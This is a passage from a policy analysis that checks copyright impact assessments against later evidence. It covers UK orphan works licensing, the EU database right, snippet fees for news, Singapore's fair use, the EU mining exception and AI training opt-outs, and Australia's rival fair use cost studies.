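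The forecast of the scheme's value could not fail in the same way, because it would have been the same even if the scheme had licensed only ten works a year. Officials reasoned that nobody would apply unless a licence was worth at least the cost of getting it, so they set the benefit equal to the cost of the search plus the scheme's administration. The forecast shows a net loss of about £37,000 only because the office pays the £267,000 set-up cost at once and recovers it over ten years. (The front page gives this loss as a gain of £0.03 million.)

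Officials' figures imply a search cost of about £78 per work. On the same reasoning, the actual benefit from 186 works a year would be about £14,500 plus administration fees. The forecast for the search element alone was £176,000.

The launch publicity showed none of this. Intellectual Property Watch's *UK Opens Access To 91 Million Orphan Works, UKIPO Says* (2014) repeated the office's estimate of how many such works existed. More than half of the 91 million were newspaper issues, and officials got that number by taking the midpoint of a range from 4% to 95%. Licensing all the works at 3,000 a year would take about 30,000 years.

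CREATe (2014), a copyright research centre, warned that the cost of compulsory searches would deter large cultural institutions. Later evidence supports this. The licence fees collected by April 2019 totalled £21,571.77, or £26 per work, about a third of the forecast cost of a search. The British Film Institute put the British Library's search costs at well over £28.60 an hour, more than twice the rate officials had used. Museums and libraries tended to prefer the EU exception, which also requires a search but has no licence fee. British institutions registered 11,368 works under it, though about 94% were items inside other works, such as illustrations in a magazine.

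Right holders doubted that applicants had searched properly. Of the 828 licensed works, 652 were still images, yet the picture agencies' association had received only 58 search requests. By August 2020, 20 people had claimed to own a work on the register, and the office had not paid any of them.

### The 2020 reviews

When the exceptions became law, officials promised a full evaluation, with a plan for how and when to measure the benefits. The reviews appeared in 2020 but measured very little. The Intellectual Property Office had set out the formal questions a year earlier, asking whether each measure had met its objectives, whether those objectives still made sense, and whether a less burdensome rule would be enough. None of these questions required a comparison with the original forecasts.

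Officials did compare the number of orphan works licences with the forecast, and they reported the shortfall. They noted that it had also reduced administrative costs and concluded that the scheme had operated broadly as intended. They found no reason to change the original assumptions, although the one taken from Canada had been wrong by a factor of eight or more.

The evidence on the exceptions was mixed. Sixty per cent of picture agencies reported lower income because of the education exception, while two large licensing bodies saw no major change in the number of licences schools and colleges took out. The British Film Institute estimated that it had saved £2.4 million in clearance costs on 45,000 titles it shows on dedicated terminals. But the Intellectual Property Office recognised that the institute would probably never have tried to clear so many. In that case the benefit is the value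 of the service to its users, which nobody had estimated. The review concluded that the expected impact "has not been conclusively proven". It did not cover the exception for private copying.

The forecast for the number of orphan works licensed was far too high, and it was the only forecast in the package that officials checked against a count. The assumption that collective schemes would go ahead if they were profitable failed for legal reasons. The court found that the evidence did not support the estimate of zero cost for private copying, but it did not find the estimate false. The reviews contain no measurement of the gains from education, quotation or public administration, and the private copying gains never had time to appear. Preservation copying had its own review.

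### Were the figures only illustrations?

Officials could reply that they never meant such numbers as predictions. The private copying assessment calls its use of SanDisk's market share "a reasonable illustration", and the Hargreaves total was a maximum. An illustration can be useful if it shows how large an effect would be under stated conditions and makes clear that those conditions are uncertain.

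This defence works for the research mining estimate, which officials described as illustrative and kept off the cover sheet. It also works for one calculation about orphan works. Officials estimated that unused orphan works in museum collections might be worth between £50 million and £130 million a year, and that the scheme would release about £2,550 of this. They included neither figure in the total.

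It does not work for private copying, where officials entered the result on the cover sheet as their "best estimate" and claimed a yearly saving to business from it. The minister signed a declaration that the document gave "a fair and reasonable view of the expected costs, benefits and impact". The musicians' society that joined the court case argued that a £258 million benefit to technology firms was unlawful state aid, but the judge rejected that argument. The illustrative £258 million makes up almost half of the £524 million that officials expected from the whole package.

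## Database rights, press fees and private copying: older forecasts checked later

Three reforms outside Britain left more evidence of their effects than the British measures did. The European Commission counted databases after their makers gained a new right, economists measured visits to Spanish news sites after Spain introduced a fee for news snippets, and researchers compared industries in Singapore after it widened fair use. Singapore's reform loosened protection, as an AI exception would. The database right and the snippet fee strengthened it, so they test the claim that stronger rights bring more investment and income. Forecasts that an exception would cost creators money and reduce output rely on the same claim in reverse.

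### The European Union's database right

In 1996 the European Union gave database makers a right that no international convention contains. For 15 years, a firm that has invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting a database's contents can stop others from copying or republishing all or a substantial part of it. The right can cover plain facts in alphabetical order, which copyright would not protect.

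According to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (2018), the directive was meant to stimulate investment and close the gap with the United States in database production. Neither aim included a numerical forecast, so later evaluators could check the direction of change but not the size of any error.

The Commission based part of its reasoning on Britain, where copyright had long covered compilations that took effort but no creativity. Britain held about half of Europe's market for online database services in 1992, according to *A drafting history and general overview of the Database Directive*, and the Commission linked this to its copyright law. But Britain also had the advantage of working in English, and the United States was ahead of Europe even though its Supreme Court had ruled in 1991 that unoriginal compilations have no copyright.

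The first check was the European Commission's *DG Internal Market and Services Working Paper* (2005). Officials counted European entries in the Gale Directory of Databases, the largest database directory. The 2018 evaluation extended the count to 2013.

| Year | European entries | State of the law |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 3,092 | Deadline for national laws, 1 January |
| 2001 | 4,085 | All the member states of the time had the right in force |
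| 2004 | 3,095 | EU Court of Justice narrowed the right in November |
| 2013 | 4,684 | Directive unchanged |

Entries rose by 32% and then fell almost back to their starting level, and the Commission concluded in 2005 that the database right's economic effect was "unproven". The Commission used 1998 as the level before the directive, although national laws were due by 1 January that year. The court's ruling cannot explain the fall, because it came only at the end of the decline.

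The United States, which never adopted such a right, served as a rough counterfactual. For every 100 American entries in the directory, Europe had about 53 in 2002, 33 in 2004 and 32 in 2013. The gap widened sharply just after the right was fully in force, then stayed much the same for nine years. The 2005 paper suggested that the right "appears to have had the opposite effect" to the one intended, but the counts cannot support that either, because Europe might have fallen further behind without the right.

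The directory is also a crude measure because it counts a small list the same as a vast archive. No official record exists, since makers do not have to register a database to protect it. Fisher, Chicot and colleagues (2019) looked for better statistics for the Commission in *Study in support of the evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC* and found none. They too judged the effect on investment unproven. A better test would compare Britain, where the right largely replaced existing protection, with countries where such protection was new.

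The 2018 evaluation added mixed evidence from the industry. In a public consultation, 50.8% of database owners thought the right encouraged investment or database production. In a separate survey, most owners said it had not influenced their own decisions to collect data, build a database or check its contents. The survey answers deserve more weight because they concern what firms did. Experts also told the evaluators that contracts generally did not address the right and that owners relied on it mainly after a dispute had begun.

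The court's 2004 rulings followed similar logic in excluding from protection databases that a firm creates as a by-product of its main business, such as football fixture lists. A league would draw up its fixtures anyway, so protecting the lists could not increase their supply.

Even so, the right survived both evaluations. In 2005 officials listed repeal among four options but expected considerable resistance from publishers, who had told them the right was crucial to their business. In 2018 the European Commission found only moderate costs and no sign that the right had blocked access to important data. An unproven benefit was enough to keep a law that firms already relied on, although it might not have justified introducing one.

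### Fees for news snippets in Germany and Spain

News aggregators such as Google News show headlines and short extracts from many newspapers, with links to the full articles. Publishers argued that readers satisfied with the extract never visited the newspaper's site, where it earns money from advertising. Germany responded by giving publishers an exclusive right over the online use of their articles, and the main publishers exercised that right jointly. Spain required aggregators to pay for extracts and did not let publishers waive the fee.

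Google closed the Spanish edition of Google News in December 2014. In Germany, publishers granted free licences. By 2016, neither country's press fee law had raised publishers' income from the major online services.

The Spanish closure also allowed economists to measure what aggregators do to newspapers. Calzada and Gil (2020), in *What Do News Aggregators Do?*, used a method called difference-in-differences:

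Effect = (change in visits to Spanish news sites) − (change in visits to French and Italian news sites)

Google News still operated in France and Italy, so the second term represents what would have happened in Spain without the closure. The working version of Calzada and Gil (2016) listed 151 sites, of which 50 were Spanish, 29 French, 40 Italian and 32 German. This counterfactual is stronger than the one for databases because the closure was sudden and the comparison countries are similar neighbours.

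Daily visits to Spanish news sites fell by 8% to 14%, and smaller outlets lost proportionately more. In Germany, Google News required publishers to opt in from October 2014. Axel Springer, a large publisher, held out at first, and visits to its sites fell by 8%. The aggregator had been bringing in more readers than it kept away, although the Spanish law was meant to compensate publishers for lost readers.

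These figures measure the effect of losing an aggregator, not the effect of a fee if Google had stayed and paid it. They also do not cover the quality of journalism, which the Smith School of Business' *A Google tax may be a bad idea after all* leaves to future research. The traffic result depends on the aggregator linking to articles. Training a model on newspaper articles does not itself send readers to the newspaper, so publishers would have less to lose if the company stopped training on them.

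### The forecast for a European press right

The European Commission knew what had happened in Germany and Spain when it proposed an EU-wide press publishers' right in September 2016. Its *Impact Assessment on the modernisation of EU copyright rules* (2016) sets out the case for the right and also assesses an exception for text and data mining.

To estimate what would happen without the policy, officials relied on a forecast by the consultancy PwC that European newspaper and magazine revenue would fall by 7.34% between 2014 and 2019. They also expected voluntary agreements with online services to develop unevenly and national laws like Spain's to remain ineffective.

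Publishers supplied the figures for the right's benefits. Belgian publishers expected an extra €27.59 million a year in licence income if unauthorised use declined, and a French newspaper association put the potential gain at €31 million. Publishers also estimated that the right could raise revenue by 10%. If that meant total revenue, the right would have more than reversed five years of expected decline. By comparison, French publishers earned €6 million in 2015 from media monitoring services, which sell press summaries to companies. Officials described media monitoring as the only area where a market for digital press licences had emerged.

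Officials acknowledged that the benefits were hard to quantify and did not add up the publishers' estimates. They compared the options using plus and minus signs instead. They gave the new right two pluses for its effect on publishers, and the entry for efficiency reads "No direct costs associated with this option."

That entry leaves out the risk that aggregators would withdraw, which officials could have valued using figures in the assessment. Other online services supplied 66% of visits to newspaper sites in France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom, traffic worth an estimated €746 million. If a closure like the Spanish one had cut visits by 8% to 14% in all four countries, and every visit were worth the same, publishers would have lost between €90 million and €158 million. Officials cited a survey in which 47% of people read extracts on these services without clicking through. They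 treated this as lost advertising income, but many of those readers might never have visited the newspaper's site.

The European Commission gave two reasons to expect a better result. An EU-wide right would give publishers more bargaining power than a national one, and publishers would be free to license on their own terms, unlike in Spain. But publishers in Germany already had an exclusive right and still received nothing. Officials pointed out that the German right applied only to certain kinds of online service, but those services had not paid either. The bargaining power argument was more plausible, because leaving the whole EU would cost Google far more than leaving Spain, but officials did not estimate how much more publishers could earn from it.

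The forecasting error for Germany and Spain was clear by 2016, when laws meant to bring in payments from the major services had brought in none. The EU adopted the right in 2019, and there is still no official comparison of its forecast with actual receipts. In May 2026 the Commission opened a review of the directive that contains the right, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks views for the review of EU copyright rules* (2026). The review will draw on an external study to assess whether the directive improved licensing. Publishers have meanwhile linked the right to AI licensing. News Media Europe (2026), a publishers' association, covers both under the same heading in its submission to the review.

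### Singapore's wider fair use

On 1 January 2005, Singapore extended its "fair dealing" copyright exception to a wider range of purposes, with a test close to American fair use. Ghafele and Gibert (2014) studied the effect on three groups of industries in *A Counterfactual Impact Analysis of Fair Use Policy on Copyright Related Industries in Singapore*. The first group makes or sells equipment useful for private copying, such as computers, disk drives and blank discs. The second consists of copyright industries such as publishing, film and broadcasting. The third is a control group that the reform should not have affected, including makers of circuit boards and sellers of cameras and office machines.

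The study fitted a straight line to each group's value added, as a share of GDP, from 1999 to 2004 and extended it to 2010 as the counterfactual. Private copying technology reached 5.02% of GDP in 2010, against a predicted 1.68%, a gap of 3.34 percentage points. The control group exceeded its prediction by 0.01 points, which left a gain of 3.33 points. The private copying technology group had been shrinking by about 2% a year before the reform and grew by about 10% a year afterwards.

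A gain of that size would be worth about €5 billion a year, or six times the output of Singapore's copyright industries in 2010. Much of it depends on the straight line, which extends for six more years the fall in copying equipment sales that followed the technology boom of the late 1990s. Yet the group had already grown by 10% in 2004, the year before the law changed. If its value added had stayed at the 1999–2004 average, the gap in money terms would have been €3.2 billion instead of €4.6 billion.

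The study's annex gives yearly figures in euros, so anyone can recalculate the result for a different year. The table shows the results of the same method for 2007, before the financial crisis, and for 2010.

| Industry group | Predicted 2007, € billion | Actual 2007 | Difference | Predicted 2010, € billion | Actual 2010 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private copying technology | 3.73 | 7.10 | +90% | 3.26 | 7.84 | +141% |
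| Copyright industries | 0.74 | 0.81 | +11% | 0.89 | 0.85 | −5% |
| Control | 0.67 | 0.92 | +38% | 0.66 | 0.69 | +5% |

In 2007 the control industries, which the law was not supposed to affect, were 38% above their prediction. Something other than fair use was evidently lifting Singapore's electronics trade. The control industries then lost 35% of their value added in 2008, so by 2010 the earlier gain was no longer visible.

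The control group has two further weaknesses. First, it is less than a tenth of the size of the private copying group, so it can have little effect on a result calculated by subtracting percentage points of GDP. Even if the control industries had doubled their predicted share, the subtraction would have removed only 0.43 of the 3.34 points. Second, difference-in-differences works only if both groups would have moved in parallel without the reform, but before 2005 private copying technology was shrinking by 1.97% a year while the control group was growing by 3.89%. Ghafele and Gibert tested this assumption themselves and reported that it did not hold.

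At about the same time, Singapore also extended copyright from 50 to 70 years after the author's death, introduced statutory damages, and revised its patent and trade mark rules. A comparison between industries cannot separate the effects of these changes from those of fair use. A later reanalysis, which tracked the 23 industries individually and allowed for their different sizes, found no statistically detectable effect on either private copying technology or the copyright industries.

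The result for the copyright industries also depends on the unit. They ended 5% below prediction in euros, but almost 30% below as a share of GDP (0.55% against a predicted 0.78%). The study is therefore only weak evidence that right holders lost little. It could not detect gains to people who copied music for their own use, because those gains do not appear in any industry's value added. It also could not show how much of the equipment went abroad, where Singapore's exception does not apply.

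Ghafele and Gibert wrote in 2014 that the reform was "correlated" with growth, and cautioned in a footnote that correlation is not causality. In the abstract of an earlier version, reproduced by infojustice, they made the stronger claim that flexible fair use "positively influences growth rates". Google had funded a 2010 report that the article draws on, but not the article itself. The research soon became part of a policy debate in Australia, where some participants in the Australian Law Reform Commission's copyright inquiry endorsed the findings and others criticised them, according to the Commission's *Evidence and law reform in the digital economy*.

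## The European Union's 2016 assessment and its 2026 review

AI developers in the European Union rely on Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive, which lets anyone mine works that the right holders have not reserved. The European Commission's September 2016 proposal would have let only universities and similar bodies mine without a licence. National governments and the European Parliament added the wider exception during negotiations, so the impact assessment that accompanied the proposal does not cover it.

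### The options for mining in 2016

The European Commission described the problem as legal uncertainty among researchers. EU law already let member states allow copying for non-commercial research, but universities often could not tell whether this covered text and data mining, or whether they needed permission on top of their journal subscriptions. Contract terms differed between publishers. National laws had also begun to diverge. Britain adopted its exception in 2014, and four other countries were discussing their own.

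Officials compared four options with a baseline in which publishers voluntarily continued adding text and data mining to their subscriptions. They rated the effects with plus and minus signs.

| Option | Who could mine without a further licence | Effect on researchers | Effect on publishers' licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Voluntary agreements | Nobody, unless publishers agreed | 0/+ | Not rated separately |
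| 2. Non-commercial exception | Anyone, for non-commercial scientific research | + | − |
| 3. Research organisations (chosen) | Universities and similar bodies, for any scientific research | ++ | − |
| 4. All scientific research | Anyone, including companies, for any scientific research | ++ | −− |

Under options 2 to 4, users would need lawful access to the works, for example through a subscription. Publishers could not use contracts to forbid mining, but could take proportionate steps to keep their systems secure. Publishers would receive no compensation, because officials expected them to keep earning money from access.

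### Licensing costs and research gains

Officials looked for signs of slow progress in Europe. In a survey, fewer than 20% of researchers in a sample of member states had mined journal articles, compared with 24% worldwide. Officials also counted academic publications about mining. The EU produced 28.2% of them, behind Asia with 32.4% but ahead of North America with 20.9%. The EU's lead over North America weakens the argument that copyright was holding Europe back, since American researchers could rely on fair use. However, the shares also reflect how much research each region publishes overall.

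To show what permissions cost, officials reused the Wellcome Trust's malaria example from Britain. The example gave separate estimates for a narrow search and a much wider one, but officials presented them as the range for a single project.

Another estimate came from University College London, which thought that checking its text and data mining against publishers' licences could cost up to £500,000 a year. The calculation assumed ten extra staff plus some of the academics' own time. That is about £56 for each of the university's 9,000 researchers. The EU had roughly 900,000 researchers in universities and public institutes at the time, so at the same rate an exception would save about £50 million a year. That figure is probably too high, because the university would save the money only if it would otherwise have hired the staff.

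Both examples also predate Britain's 2014 exception, as officials acknowledged in a footnote. By 2016 British universities no longer needed an EU law to make these savings. Elsewhere, thirteen scientific publishers promised in 2013 to include non-commercial mining in university subscriptions at no extra cost, and by the end of 2015 subscribers could mine about half of scientific journal content through CrossRef's shared service. Officials included these developments in their baseline but did not reduce the cost figures to match.

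The largest number in the mining chapter came from an expert group that had advised the Commission in 2014. Officials reported that clearer rules might raise research productivity by 2%, the same figure Jisc had assumed in 2012, and GDP growth by 0.26%. If the GDP figure means that the economy would be 0.26% larger, the gain would be almost €40 billion a year. But research and development spending in the EU, by companies as well as universities, was only about 2% of GDP, so making all of that work 2% more productive would be worth about 0.04% of GDP. The rest, more than four fifths of the total, would have to come from the wider effects of new discoveries. Those effects may appear over decades, but they are very different from the savings in permission costs that officials had documented.

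They also cited new British projects, including searches for molecular pathways linked to Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, as a first sign of success. They gave no count of these projects and did not establish whether the 2014 exception had made them possible.

### Why officials chose research organisations

The argument that publishers would lose little drew on a 2014 study of the economic effects of several copyright exceptions, which the consultancy Charles River Associates carried out for the Commission. The consultancy distinguished between selling access to an article and selling permission to mine it, and found no evidence of a separate market for mining among academic users. If universities pay nothing extra for mining, publishers lose no income from an exception and still sell the subscription. Officials estimated that subscriptions from public research bodies made up about 70%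 of scientific publishers' revenue.

Publishers might also raise subscription prices if mining made their journals more valuable. British ministers had used a similar argument for private copying and lost in court because they lacked evidence. The Commission had a stronger case, because publishers had already added mining to some subscriptions and officials had seen no substantial rise in price. But the same evidence implies that the exception had a smaller benefit, because it saved universities only the work of checking the terms where a publisher already allowed mining for free.

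Officials preferred Option 3 to Option 2 mainly because of research partnerships with companies. In the EU's research programme for 2007 to 2013, 34% of project consortia combined at least one private company with non-commercial partners, and these consortia received about 67% of the EU's funding. A rule limited to non-commercial research would probably have excluded them. This is the best-supported part of the comparison because it is based on recorded spending, although the figures do not show how many of the projects involved mining.

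Option 4 would have extended the exception to companies' own research. Publishers already sold mining rights to drug companies, and an industry estimate put this market in Europe at more than €56 million by 2019. Two large publishers had 302 such licences with life-science companies. Officials noted that companies had not asked for an exception and would still pay for extras such as well-formatted data. They concluded that Option 4 would cost publishers much more without solving any reported problem.

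This treats lost fees as a cost without counting the companies' savings as a gain. Britain had done the reverse in 2012, dismissing publishers' lost fees as a transfer. Both treatments are incomplete, because the effect on Europe depends on what share of the fees came from abroad and how much both sides spent negotiating. The Commission had no figures for either, so its two minus signs show who would lose but not whether Europe as a whole would.

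### Lawful access on the open web

Officials used one sentence to set aside material that anyone can read online. They did not discuss the effect on its right holders, which they considered marginal because every option required the user to have lawful access.

That reasoning works for a journal behind a paywall. The publisher decides who gets in, so it can charge for access even when it cannot charge for mining. On a free website everyone has lawful access, so requiring it gives the owner nothing to sell. The owner may earn money from advertising or hope readers will commission work, but a program that copies the page contributes to neither.

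In 2016 the omission made little difference to the options under study, because they covered only scientific research, and a linguist analysing news pages does not normally compete with the newspaper. Officials also did not analyse music and film, because they had found no evidence of significant effects there. They knew that mining was also used outside research, and mentioned in a footnote that businesses used web scraping, the automatic copying of web pages, for marketing and other commercial purposes. None of the four options covered that activity, so the negotiators had no estimate to adapt when they decided to permit it.

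### How the wider exception entered the directive

The Council, which represents national governments, introduced the wider exception in its negotiating position of 25 May 2018. Its text let member states allow anyone to make temporary copies of lawfully accessible works for mining, unless the right holder had reserved that use. Parliament's position of 12 September 2018 contained a similar optional article, with machine-readable reservations. In the final talks, which ended in February 2019, negotiators made the exception compulsory for all member states. They also dropped the Council's limit to temporary copies, so users may keep copies for as long as mining requires.

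The directive's preamble cites legal certainty and private-sector innovation as reasons for the addition. It mentions government services, business decisions and the development of new technologies, but contains no figures. Neither the Council nor Parliament appears to have published an estimate of the addition's effects. In a 2016 agreement on law-making, they had committed to assessing their own substantial amendments, but only when they considered it appropriate and necessary.

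The closest option in the 2016 assessment was Option 4, which officials had rejected.

| | Option 3, proposed in 2016 | Option 4, rejected in 2016 | Article 4, adopted in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may mine | Research organisations | Anyone with lawful access | Anyone with lawful access |
| For what purpose | Scientific research | Scientific research | Any |
| Can right holders opt out? | No | No | Yes |
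| Can a contract forbid it? | No | No | Yes |

A version of Option 3 became Article 3 of the directive. Article 4 allows more purposes than Option 4 but lets owners refuse. This right to refuse largely resolves the objection to Option 4, because a scientific publisher can reserve the rights to its journals and go on selling licences to drug companies.

The annual loss to right holders under such a rule can be written as:

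Fees lost = F × (1 − r)

F is the fees developers would pay without an exception, and r is the share of those fees that right holders protect by reserving their works. If F were €56 million and publishers protected 90% of the market, the loss would be €5.6 million a year. If they protected only half, it would be €28 million. Fees for mining free websites were close to zero in 2016, so they would have added almost nothing to the loss. Article 4 would therefore have appeared to cost little under the Commission's method.

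The estimate would also have gone out of date within a few years, because F for the open web depends on a market that barely existed at the time. An assessment in 2018 could not have priced licences for training chatbots, but it could have stated that the forecast depended on this market staying small and that r depended on a reservation system nobody had yet built. It could also have recommended an early review of both.

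The EU's 2024 AI Act extended the role of reservations by requiring companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever they are based, to have a policy for identifying and respecting them. These companies must also publish a summary of their training data. Negotiators added both duties in 2023, two years after the Commission published its impact assessment for the law.

### Parliament's demands and the Commission's review

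Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution on copyright and generative AI on 10 March 2026. Its rapporteur was Axel Voss, a German conservative who had also led Parliament's work on the 2019 directive. *Copyright Is becoming industrial policy*, a September 2026 opinion piece in Encompass, describes the resolution as a call for an additional licensing framework and stronger control for right holders. According to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), Parliament considers that existing law, including the AI Act, does not deal adequately with licensing or possible infringements.

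The Commission accepted much of the diagnosis but did not commit to changing Article 4. It promised to examine the effect of the mining exceptions, explore new measures to help the parties agree on licences, and consider ways to strengthen enforcement. It was also finishing a study of a central register of reservations based on digital fingerprints, which identify a work from its content. With such a register, a photographer could reserve a picture once, and a developer could recognise copies of it on other people's websites. This would raise r for right holders with no website of their own, although someone would have to pay for the register and for checking billions of items against it.

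The formal process began on 13 May 2026 with a Commission "call for evidence for an impact assessment", reproduced in Europalov's *Opphavsrettsmiljø for europeisk kreativitet og innovasjon* (2026), a Norwegian summary of planned EU laws. Its stated aims include making Europe's creative sectors more competitive and easing licensing between right holders and AI providers. According to the Authors' Rights Initiative's *Report on the review of the 2019 EU rules on copyright* (2026), 432 organisations had replied by the time the call closed on 25 June.

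The Commission is also evaluating the 2019 directive with a separate survey. *Europe's next copyright reform moves a step closer to reality*, a post on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, reports that the survey asks how far right holders have used opt-outs, which is part of the evidence needed to estimate r. According to the post, respondents could choose from ten categories of right holders' representative but only one for research organisations, and none for individual researchers or other end users. In 2016 the Commission also depended on figures from the interested parties, and the new survey may again produce more detailed evidence on losses than on benefits.

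A targeted consultation followed from 29 September to 3 November. The European Commission's *La Commission sollicite un retour d'information sur les défis* lists four themes: AI, piracy of live events, payments to performers and music producers, and scientific research. On AI, the Commission's *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment* has separate pages on licensing and enforcement and on imitations of performers.

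The Commission expects to present any legislative proposal during 2027, according to OPI's *European Commission Paves the Way for a New Reform* (2026), a notice from the Greek copyright office. The Commission normally publishes its impact assessment with the proposal, so in December 2026 there is still no official estimate of how much Article 4 has cost right holders or benefited developers. The Commission also plans a wider strategy on AI in the cultural sector, due in early 2027, but it will not prepare an impact assessment for it, according to the call for evidence for the *AI Strategy for the Cultural and Creative Sectors*.

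### Are the opt-outs working?

Kluwer Copyright Blog's *A Blind Spot at the Heart of EU Copyright and AI Policymaking?* argues that opt-outs have given right holders little bargaining power because no technical standard is widely adopted, most developers are outside the EU, and the AI Act's duties have had little visible effect on them. Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the widely used open licences, likewise complains in *Key Issues* (2026), its notes for the autumn consultation, that developers do not respect existing tools such as robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid.

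If these accounts are right, r is well below the share of works that owners have reserved. Suppose owners reserve works worth 80% of potential fees, but developers respect only half of those reservations. The effective r would be 40%. Legally, ignoring a reservation is an infringement, not an effect of the exception. An assessment should count losses from infringement separately, because better enforcement could recover them without any change to Article 4.

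Official evidence on compliance should improve. The Commission's AI Office gained powers to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models in August 2026. Those rules require developers to summarise their training data and list the top 10% of internet domains they scraped, or for small firms the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. Comparing these lists with websites' published opt-outs would give a rough count of those that developers ignored, but it would miss smaller sites and works copied onto other people's pages.

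The economist Bartłomiej Biga defends the opt-out as a compromise in *The Battle for Data* (2026), a policy brief for the Lisbon Council, a think tank. He argues that the European rule spares developers from licensing every item and still gives owners control, but sacrifices some of the GDP gains that an unlimited exception could bring. In his view, easier access to data always means smaller direct benefits for its owners. Meta, which trains AI models, paid for the research.

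That trade-off applies to the fee but not to transaction costs. In the same brief, Biga also calls for standardised, machine-readable reservations, which would make it cheaper for owners to opt out and for developers to comply.

### Questions for the next impact assessment

The Kluwer post on the "blind spot" also objects that the Commission's call for evidence refers to the use of works by AI as if it were one activity. Training draws on billions of items, and nobody can reliably trace the value of the result to any one of them. A chatbot that looks up a current news article to answer a question uses an identifiable work, and does so again with each new query. Licensing is much easier for this second kind of use, and the post reports that most known deals involve it. For training, the post favours a collective payment or a levy.

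Companies have bought whole archives for training, so the claim that individual training licences are unworkable is slightly overstated. It is more convincing for single authors, whose works are too small a part of any dataset to justify a negotiation.

The distinction affects the counterfactual. If officials count all AI licences together, they may assume from fast growth in deals for looking up news that a change to the training exception would put that income at risk. Low training fees could also lead them to underestimate what publishers stand to lose when chatbots answer questions from their articles. Separate forecasts would avoid both mistakes, but the post expresses concern that the categories in the call for evidence will carry over into the impact assessment and then the law.

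The courts may also change the baseline. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice about a publisher's articles and Google's Gemini chatbot. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026) calls it the first case on generative AI and copyright to reach that court. The court's adviser on the case, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, delivered a non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026.

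*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) considers the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. It discusses them anyway and finds that training involves copying. It also concludes that the three-step test gives no reason to interpret the mining exception differently.

That conclusion depends partly on the exception's economic effects, which nobody had estimated when it became law. If developers and copyright owners build a large licensing market for training, owners could argue that unlicensed training conflicts with a normal way of earning money from their works. Developers would answer that the market covers works whose owners have reserved their rights, and that the exception does not apply to those works.

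If the Court decides that Article 4 covers training, the Commission's baseline will be that developers in Europe may train on unreserved works for free, and a new licensing duty would count as a cost to developers and a gain to owners. If the Court decides that Article 4 does not cover training, developers will already need licences for copying in the EU, and a new exception would reduce owners' income. The Commission could therefore reach opposite results from the same data on deals. It could prepare estimates for both outcomes now, but it would still need a figure for the fees developers would pay if they needed permission.

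## Australia: rival cost-benefit studies and the Productivity Commission

In 2016 two consultancies assessed the same proposed change to Australian copyright law and reached opposite conclusions. PwC, working for right holders, put the possible loss of national income at $1.3 billion. Ernst & Young, working for the government, expected a net benefit but could not express it in dollars. (Sums in this section are in Australian dollars unless marked otherwise.)

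Australia's fair dealing system allows unlicensed copying only if it is fair and serves a listed purpose, such as research, criticism, parody or news reporting. In 2013 the Australian Law Reform Commission proposed replacing the list with American-style fair use, under which a court can accept any purpose, or, failing that, lengthening the list. The commission wanted courts to consider text and data mining under fair use, because mining does not exploit an author's expression.

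The Law Reform Commission's case was mainly legal and did not include an economic cost-benefit analysis. The two studies tried to provide one while the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, was reviewing the whole intellectual property system.

### PwC's estimate of lost income

Four collecting societies, which license works and pass the fees to the copyright owners, commissioned PwC's *Understanding the costs and benefits of introducing a 'fair use' exception* (2016) together with the media companies Foxtel and News Corp Australia. PwC compared fair use with how people actually behaved rather than with what the Copyright Act allowed. This baseline tends to reduce the measured benefits, because legalising a use that owners already tolerate changes little.

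To estimate the effect on creators, PwC used evidence from Canada, which added education to its fair dealing list in 2012. Canadian education authorities then issued guidelines that treated much classroom copying as free, and most schools stopped paying. School licence fees fell by 98.6% in 2013. PwC calculated the ratio between the lost fees and the decline in educational publishing, then applied it to Australia.

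| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in value added of Canadian educational publishing | C$767 million − C$643 million | C$124 million |
| Yearly licence fees lost in Canadian education | | C$41 million |
| Value added lost per dollar of fees | 124 ÷ 41 | about 3 |
| Yearly fees of Australian collecting societies | | $437.7 million |
| Possible loss of Australian GDP | 437.7 × 3 | about $1,313 million |

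The fourth step is the easiest to fault. The Canadian change affected educational copying, but the $437.7 million also includes fees for music, television and film unrelated to schools. Australian schools and universities paid the two main education societies about $119 million a year. Applying PwC's ratio to that sum gives $357 million, and even that figure assumes that schools and universities would stop paying altogether.

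The ratio of three is also doubtful, because it rests on the assumption that the lost fees caused the whole decline in Canadian educational publishing. Oxford University Press, which closed its Canadian schools business, had reported that the country's purchases of educational materials fell by nearly 50% over a decade. Nelson, another publisher, told a court handling its insolvency that schools were spending less on new courses and using more second-hand textbooks and free online resources. PwC had cited the Oxford closure as an effect of the copyright change.

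The table below shows how much the result depends on these two assumptions. A ratio of one means that the copyright industries lose only the fees.

| Yearly loss of value added, $ million | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All collecting societies' fees end ($437.7 million) | 1,313 | 875 | 438 |
| All education fees end ($119 million) | 357 | 238 | 119 |
| Schools stop paying for disputed uses only ($18.3 million) | 55 | 37 | 18 |

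The last row uses Ernst & Young's estimate for schools. None of these sums is a loss to the whole economy, because schools would spend the saved fees on something else and many people who left publishing would find other work. PwC classed licence fees as transfers earlier in its study, but it estimated the GDP loss without deducting what schools would save.

PwC's other evidence on creative output came from surveys. Between 34% and 37% of creators affiliated with the Canadian collecting society said they would produce fewer works or spend less time creating if the guidelines reduced their income. These answers support the claim that lower income reduces output, but they do not show that each dollar of lost fees causes the loss of two more dollars of output.

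### Administration and court costs

PwC also estimated that Australian collecting societies save creators $940 million a year in transaction costs. It used a British study of university licensing, which compared a single collecting society with separate negotiation by every owner, to calculate that separate negotiation would cost owners 18 times as much. It then multiplied the roughly $52 million that Australian societies spent on transactions by 18.

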